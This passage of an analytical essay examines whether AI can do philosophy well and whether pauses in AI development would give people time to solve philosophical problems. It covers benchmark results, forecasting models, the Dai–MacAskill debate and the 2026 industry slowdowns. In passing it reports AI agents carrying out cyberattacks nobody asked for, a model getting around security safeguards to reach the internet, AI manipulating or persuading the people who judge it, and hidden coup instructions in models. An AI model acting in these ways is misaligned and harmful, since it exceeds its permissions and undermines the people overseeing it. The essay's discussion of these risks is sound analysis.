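The main weakness is that a method could work well on checkable questions and badly on others. In science, people may do well by looking for the simplest theory that fits the data. In ethics, success may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and tests in physics give developers no direct reason to prefer one set of moral intuitions to another. Suppose 100 AIs take the tests, and the ten best have nearly equal scores but split evenly over whether it is always wrong to kill one person to save five. Developers couldn't use the scores to choose between the two groups.

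Bentham's Bulldog recognises this problem. He suggests that training might produce accurate intuitions in general, since many human errors come from biases that a superintelligence would not have. For example, people care too little about the size of a disaster because they can't picture large numbers. He also suggests combining the views of several top performers, so that the peculiarities of any one method do less harm. But if the tests leave ten AIs evenly split, combining their views would produce a compromise, which is not necessarily the right answer.

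In 2023, someone who had discussed similar ideas with Dai predicted that AI would make forecasting, cross-examination and consistency checks so easy that opinions would converge strongly, in philosophy as well as science. Dai said he hadn't seen enough detail to judge, and that he is sceptical of new ideas in philosophy and AI safety because many don't work out. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* mentions an acquaintance of Dai's who was fairly sure they had a way to make AI good at philosophy but was too busy to publish it.

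Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60 percent chance that AI could in principle find the right moral answers, though he doesn't calculate this figure. It covers any method, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and has no time limit. Someone who accepts it, and who thinks there is an even chance that developers would succeed within 20 years of AGI if success is possible, should give a 30 percent chance of success by then. Bentham's Bulldog is more confident that AI will come closer to the right answers than people do, even if it doesn't reach them.

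### How well do present models do?

Bentham's Bulldog judges that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic measurement, which combines three tests into a single score where 0 represents random guessing.

| Test | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
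|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that shouldn't contradict each other | 567 checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictors or copies of itself | 407 questions | 20% | about 100 |

The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024. The team worked with Anthropic, so it would be useful for others to repeat the tests, but the method doesn't obviously favour Anthropic's models.

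LMCA grew out of the 2025 dataset. One of its examples is an attempt to derive a claim about what someone ought to do from purely factual premises:

- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The "ought" comes from the claim that all her beliefs are true. Three experts rated the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, gave it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. But they found that models trained to reason at length before answering usually did no better on the dataset.

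According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average expert rating. The ceiling is 85 because experts don't fully agree with each other. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so the test mostly measures agreement with her judgment. In the 2025 version, the model-written arguments were disproportionately weak, so a model could gain points by recognising their style. Cooper and colleagues expect models to start reaching the ceiling around August 2027. After that, the test won't distinguish a model that is as good as the experts from a better one, and the builders of a ladder would need to make that distinction.

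On DTBench, Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for guessing. Those questions have correct answers because they concern what follows from a situation or a theory, not which theory is right. According to Epoch AI, another 130 questions ask for models' own attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and these don't count towards the score because there is no agreed answer. A model can therefore apply theories of rational choice almost perfectly while people have no way of telling whether it favours the right one.

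One topic of Dai's own interview with Forethought was whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. Scores on the index have kept rising, so it doesn't show progress in philosophical judgment stalling. But Cooper and colleagues also cite an early 2026 METR report, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress is easy to check.

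### Able to do philosophy, and disposed to do it

Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI's ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse after careful thought and its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the ability by default, though it might come too late to help with earlier decisions. He worries more about the disposition, because a superintelligence could know exactly how people would extend their idea of honesty to a new case after careful thought, and still act on a different idea.

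He calls this kind of philosophy "human-like" because he doubts that every question has an objectively correct answer. Intelligent aliens would probably agree with us about how to tell whether a new technology is safe, since there are facts about which machines fail, but they might not agree about how to extend the concept of fairness. If so, an AI that learned to reason well about engineering would not automatically learn the human way of reasoning about ethics.

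Training can change a model's philosophical leanings without giving it a reason to change them. In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games that resemble a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. After training, 24 of its answers to DTBench's 130 attitude questions had moved from evidential decision theory, which favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, to causal decision theory, which favours taking both. Only two had moved the other way.

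Carlsmith recommends letting models reflect on their views in a safe setting and observing how those views change. He also recommends training models on examples from the best human thinkers, especially examples of people applying a principle to a new case they actually face. He would inspect how models reason as well as what they conclude. Law is a natural source of such cases, because judges with different views about the nature of law can reach different judgments from the same statutes. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether models understand those views and can apply them.

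Unlike Dai, Carlsmith doesn't think people need a general solution to metaphilosophy first. It takes no subtle philosophy to recognise that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its aims, and societies survive many philosophical mistakes. He suggests building AI that reliably avoids such obvious wrongs, then using it to work out how to handle the harder questions.

He sees manipulation as a likely exception. An advanced AI could predict people's reactions much better than a parent can predict a child's, so it would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them were acceptable. Often it couldn't ask them, because there might be no time or the case might be too complicated for them to understand. The AI might also know that people would say yes if it described the case one way and no if it described it another, so its choice of wording would determine their answer. People can't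 put this question off until AI can help, because the AI they used to study manipulation would already be able to manipulate them.

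## How likely is philosophy to be ready in time, and how much would delay help?

Philosophy will be ready in time if people have the answers they need, or a trustworthy method for finding them, before AGI arrives. A forecaster can estimate the chance of this by combining a forecast of when a philosophical problem will be solved with an AI timeline. Here, "solved" means someone has an answer good enough to act on.

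### Which comes first?

The simplest approach is to treat both hazard rates as constant, so that halving the median wait doubles the rate. If the two dates are independent, the chance that the solution comes first is its share of the two rates added together, which simplifies to

m_AI/(m_AI + m_phil)

where m_AI is the median wait for AGI and m_phil is the median wait for the solution. If philosophy's median is 100 years, the chance is 9 percent when AGI's median is 10 years (10/110) and 23 percent when it is 30 years (30/130).

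| Median wait for AGI | Philosophy's median is 30 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 10 years | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 30 years | 50% | 23% | 9% |

These inputs are illustrative. Dai says that metaphilosophy may take at least multiple decades, and thirty years is near the low end of what he might mean. Mathematical conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, and a 9 percent chance of settling what makes an act right by 2046 corresponds to a median of nearly 150 years. Both figures are for reaching proof or agreement, so an answer that is only good enough to act on could come sooner. The AGI timelines in the rows range from roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate to somewhat longer than Ege Erdil's.

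A constant rate of AGI arrival gives AGI a substantial chance of coming late, which helps philosophy. If AGI came in exactly 10 years, the chance of a solution by then would be 7 percent instead of 9. The effect is larger when timelines are broad. If AGI is equally likely to come in exactly 3 years or exactly 40, philosophy has a 2 percent chance of being ready in the early case and a 24 percent chance in the late one, or 13 percent overall. More than nine-tenths of that 13 percent comes from the late case, so anyone who expects philosophy to be ready without a speed-up is mostly relying on AGI being late.

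### What a speed-up would add

AI might speed up philosophy before AGI arrives. Suppose again that AGI comes in exactly 10 years, and that philosophy progresses ten times as fast in the last three. Philosophers would get the equivalent of 37 years of ordinary progress (7 + 3 × 10), and the chance of a solution would rise from 7 percent to 23 percent.

| Speed of philosophy in the last three years | Equivalent ordinary years | Chance of a solution before AGI |
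|---|---|---|
| Half the usual speed | 8.5 | 6% |
| Usual speed | 10 | 7% |
| 10 times faster | 37 | 23% |
| 100 times faster | 307 | 88% |

The length of the speedup matters as much as its size. If philosophy ran ten times faster for only the last six months, the chance of it being ready in time would be 10 percent. AI that becomes good at philosophy only when it reaches AGI does not raise these figures, though it could still help people who had postponed the important decisions.

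The table includes a row for half speed because Wei Dai thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, by arguing persuasively for bad ideas and helping people defend bad ideas of their own. Halving the speed lowers the chance of solving philosophy in time by only one percentage point, because philosophy is so slow to begin with. But the table doesn't account for the greater danger that people will think they have a solution when they don't.

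The formula for two medians fails if fast AI and fast philosophy have a common cause. It assumes that news of an early AGI tells a forecaster nothing about philosophy, and this is false if the same AI systems speed up both. Suppose there are two equally likely cases:

- AI progress is fast. AGI comes in 5 years, and philosophy runs 20 times faster in the last two of them.
- AI progress is slow. AGI comes in 30 years, and philosophy never speeds up.

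Philosophy has a 26 percent chance of being ready in time in the fast case and a 19 percent chance in the slow one. Without the speed-up in philosophy, the chance in the fast case would be only 3 percent. Early AGI normally makes philosophy less likely to be ready, but here it makes it slightly more likely. A forecaster therefore can't choose an AI timeline and a speed for philosophy separately. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 because AI is automating research has to consider whether AI will also automate philosophy, and someone who expects AI to be weak at philosophy has to consider whether AGI will still arrive early.

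David Deutsch thinks AGI requires a theory of knowledge. If he is right, that theory is certain to come before AGI, whatever the median estimates of when each will arrive. His view is an extreme case of a common cause affecting both progress in philosophy and AI timelines.

### How the value of a delay changes with its length

The time until AGI also depends partly on what people decide. In 2025, Dai and William MacAskill disagreed about how much slowing AI down would help. Dai thought that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, at least one serious problem would probably remain unsolved. He gave three examples. Securing the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness, defending people against manipulation by AI may depend on metaphilosophy, and AGI might leave no good solution to the concentration of power. He also worried that if a movement formed to solve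 these problems, its members' careers and friendships would come to depend on having good solutions, and they would resist evidence that a pause was necessary.

MacAskill replied that people should ask how much good they can expect to do, rather than whether they can reduce a problem to an acceptable level. He favours slowing AI down, particularly around the time it reaches human level. He is concerned with the length of the "software-only intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves itself through better software without needing more chips. He argues that the value of lengthening this period grows at most logarithmically. If the growth is logarithmic, each doubling is worth the same amount, so going from 6 months to 1 year is worth as much as going from 10 years to 20, and is far easier to achieve.

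He gave several reasons to think that returns diminish at least this quickly:

- Most problems are like this, especially in research.
- There is a limit to how much anyone can gain, because a problem can't be more than completely solved.
- A short delay already prevents people from being taken by surprise. It may also be enough to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can go on to a very good future.

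The second reason is weaker than it looks. A limit means that returns must diminish eventually, but they could rise for decades first.

The logarithm has some support from Owen Cotton-Barratt's model, in which each doubling of the total work on a problem is equally likely to bring the solution. But that total includes past work, which amounts to about 33 years at today's pace if work on a problem has always grown by 3 percent a year, as assumed earlier. If philosophers continue at today's pace, going from 10 extra years to 20 adds about 14 times as much to the chance of a solution as going from 6 months to 1 year. MacAskill's comparison holds only if nearly all the relevant work happens during the explosion. This could be true if millions of AI systems do philosophy then, or if the problem is so new that people have hardly started on it. It is less plausible if human philosophers are working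 on old questions.

### When several problems all need solutions

Dai said his original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he offered three reasons why longer pauses might be worth more for each extra year. The most important is that a near-best future may require people to solve several problems, with failure on any one of them losing most of the value. To illustrate this, he asked MacAskill to compare

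*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

with *f*^4. Here *f* can be the chance of solving one problem during a pause of *x* years. It starts at 50 percent, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving all of them is *f*^4. The last column of the table adds a case Dai didn't discuss, in which there is an even chance that one idea would solve all four.

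| Length of pause | One problem (*f*) | Four independent problems (*f*^4) | Four problems, even chance of a shared solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 53% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 73% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 85% |

With one problem, each decade of delay adds half as much to the chance of solving it as the decade before. With four independent problems, the second decade adds slightly more to the chance of solving them all than the first, 27 percentage points instead of 25. The first year of the pause adds 1.8 points and the eleventh adds 2.9.

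However, returns on *f*^4 rise only up to year 10. If *u* is the chance of failing on one problem, so that *f* = 1 − *u*, the value of an extra year is proportional to *u*(1 − *u*)^3. This is largest at year 10, when *u* is one quarter and each problem has a 75 percent chance of a solution. With *n* problems, returns rise until *u* falls to 1/*n*, so they would rise for 20 years with eight problems and for 30 years with sixteen. With only two, they would diminish from the start.

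The result depends on the assumption that the four problems are independent. If one method would solve them all, the chance of solving them all is simply *f*, and returns diminish from the beginning. A 50% chance that such a method exists is enough to remove the rising returns, as the last column shows. Dai thinks a solution to metaphilosophy would help with the whole class of philosophical problems, so independence is a doubtful assumption for his list. It is more plausible for problems of different kinds. For example, knowing which beings are conscious wouldn't stop a few people from using AI to seize power.

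The comparison also counts three solutions out of four as a complete failure. If each solution has value by itself, the relevant measure is the expected number of solutions, 4*f*, which has diminishing returns. This is close to MacAskill's point about expected benefit. His view fits better when each problem does separate damage, and Dai's when one mistake ruins everything.

Even so, rejecting independence isn't enough to give MacAskill logarithmic returns. On the curve for one problem, going from 6 months to 1 year adds 1.6 points, while going from 10 years to 20 adds 12.5. Returns on that curve always diminish, but much more slowly than he expects.

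Dai's starting point is also quite hopeful, since it gives each problem an even chance of being solved without any pause. If each problem instead starts with no chance of being solved and has a median solution time of 100 years, the chance of solving four independent problems is only 6 percent after a century, and each extra year adds more to that chance than the year before until year 200. A pause of a few years would then almost certainly be too short to solve all four. Needing all four solutions also makes it much harder to finish before AGI arrives. If the median time is 100 years for each problem and 10 years for AGI, the chance of solving all four before AGI is about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 11 for a single problem.

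### Dai's other reasons, and uncertainty about thresholds

Dai also expects the later years of a pause to be more productive, because he hopes people will use the time to enhance human intelligence. Suppose philosophy has a 50 percent chance of being solved within 100 years at its present speed, but the speed doubles after 20 years and again after 40. The chance of a solution is then 13 percent after 20 years, 34 percent after 40 and 62 percent after 60, so each period of 20 years adds more than the last. This argument applies only to very long pauses, because children born after a pause began would contribute nothing in the first ten years. It also assumes that the enhancement works and that people accept it.

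His remaining reason is that there may be a threshold of progress, intellectual or otherwise, at which humanity would reach a nearly optimal decision about AI, such as continuing to pause until the overall risk is acceptable. The last bit of time before that threshold would be extremely valuable, because it would secure everything that follows.

A threshold produces rising returns only if people have some idea where it is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 30 years, each extra year of delay is equally likely to be the decisive one, so every year has the same expected value. If nearer dates are more likely than distant ones, returns diminish even though there is a threshold. MacAskill similarly said that great uncertainty about how hard the problems are makes rising returns difficult to justify. Someone who shares that uncertainty should give less weight to the threshold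 argument. The uncertainty doesn't affect Dai's point about several problems in the same way, because his point depends on how many problems there are and how closely they are related.

### Alternatives to a pause

MacAskill thinks people can also make progress without slowing AI down. They could train AI specifically for these problems, so that it becomes useful months earlier. They could arrange in advance for people to use AI on the problems, and for the most important decision-makers to care about the results. They could take simpler steps against the worst outcomes, such as requiring AI to obey the law and checking models for hidden instructions that would help someone stage a coup.

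On the earlier figures, getting AI to help with philosophy sooner could add as much progress as years of delay. If AI makes philosophy ten times faster, having that AI six months earlier adds 4.5 years of progress at the ordinary pace. Dai again objects that AI may learn to persuade its human judges instead of making real progress, in which case decision-makers who listen to it might be worse off. This objection doesn't apply to MacAskill's simpler steps, such as looking for hidden instructions in a model, because they don't require solving metaphilosophy.

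Another participant asked Dai what he would do if there were no pause and he had a billion dollars to spend on AI labour. Dai said it would depend on the AI, but that he had recently come to think people are terrible at high-level strategy as well as philosophy. He might therefore start by asking a strategically competent AI what to ask it, if he had some reason to trust its answers. He also conceded that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science.

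People who favour a pause also disagree about when to have it. One commenter told Dai that a year of pause might be ten times as useful once AI can help significantly with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause could set a precedent and give people time to make AI better at philosophy, which would make a later pause more productive. Without the early pause, the AI available during the later one might be excellent at mathematics and at influencing people but poor at philosophy. He agrees that the best time is unclear if political support will last for only one short pause.

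The risks of a pause may also grow with its length. In a 2023 debate, a critic pointed out that computer hardware would keep improving while companies weren't allowed to train better models. If the performance available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, so AI could improve very suddenly when the pause ended. The critic also expected research to move to countries with weaker rules, and feared that a world government strong enough to prevent this could become a permanent tyranny. Another participant put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 percent. These risks could cancel the extra benefit Dai expects from the later years of a long pause, though they don't show that such a pause would be a mistake.

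### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies began to slow down this year, though by much less than Dai wants. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for slower improvement in what AI models can do in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if people use the time to advance alignment, which means getting AI to behave as intended.

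Leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI went further later that month and delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

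Amodei didn't ask for the year or two to give philosophers more time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a good reason to do alignment research with recent models, but most philosophy doesn't need a model, so people could have used three extra years from 2023 to work on consciousness or metaethics. Amodei does say that a delay would give society more time to debate how to use the technology, a benefit closer to Dai's concerns.

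On 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic had to slow down enough to proceed safely. The company has moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security aren't good enough by January.

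Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If AGI is four generations away, a 90-day wait after each would add about a year, and a 14-day wait would add eight weeks. These are upper limits, because companies could continue other research while they waited.

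The table shows how much such delays would add to the chance of solving philosophical problems, assuming each postpones AGI by its full length. The column for a slow problem uses a median of 100 years and starts from zero, and the other columns use Dai's curves.

| Delay | One slow problem | One problem (*f*) | Four independent problems (*f*^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
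| One year | 0.7 points | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Two years | 1.4 points | 6.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Twenty years | 13 points | 38 points | 52 points |

On Dai's view, Amodei's delay of a year or two would achieve little for philosophy unless it led to a longer pause, while MacAskill's view implies that it could achieve a great deal. If the period in which AI rapidly improves itself would otherwise last six months, two extra years would make it five times as long, and multiplying it by five again would take another ten years. But MacAskill's curve covers more than philosophy, and much of the benefit of a short delay may come from better security and fewer surprises.

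It is also unclear whether this year's measures have delayed AGI by their full duration. Both companies kept releasing leading models while they slowed down, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. However, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants them required by law.

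In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticises Dario Amodei for not explaining why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. That objection applies to a pause that excludes those states, so thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. This matters for philosophy because the delays that help most in the table are longer than any company could maintain alone. thezvi also finds that AI companies haven't given outside evaluators all the access they promised, which would make a longer slowdown harder to verify.

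In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of delaying it for a fixed time. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

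A limit of this kind could help philosophy more than a short delay, because it could last for decades and might keep AI at a level where people can still check its arguments. But perplexity doesn't measure how well a model reasons about philosophy, and a limit that allows superintelligence could already be too high for people to judge the model's philosophical reasoning. Altman calls how much smarter than people AI should become "a very deep question" and expects that society will soon have to decide it.
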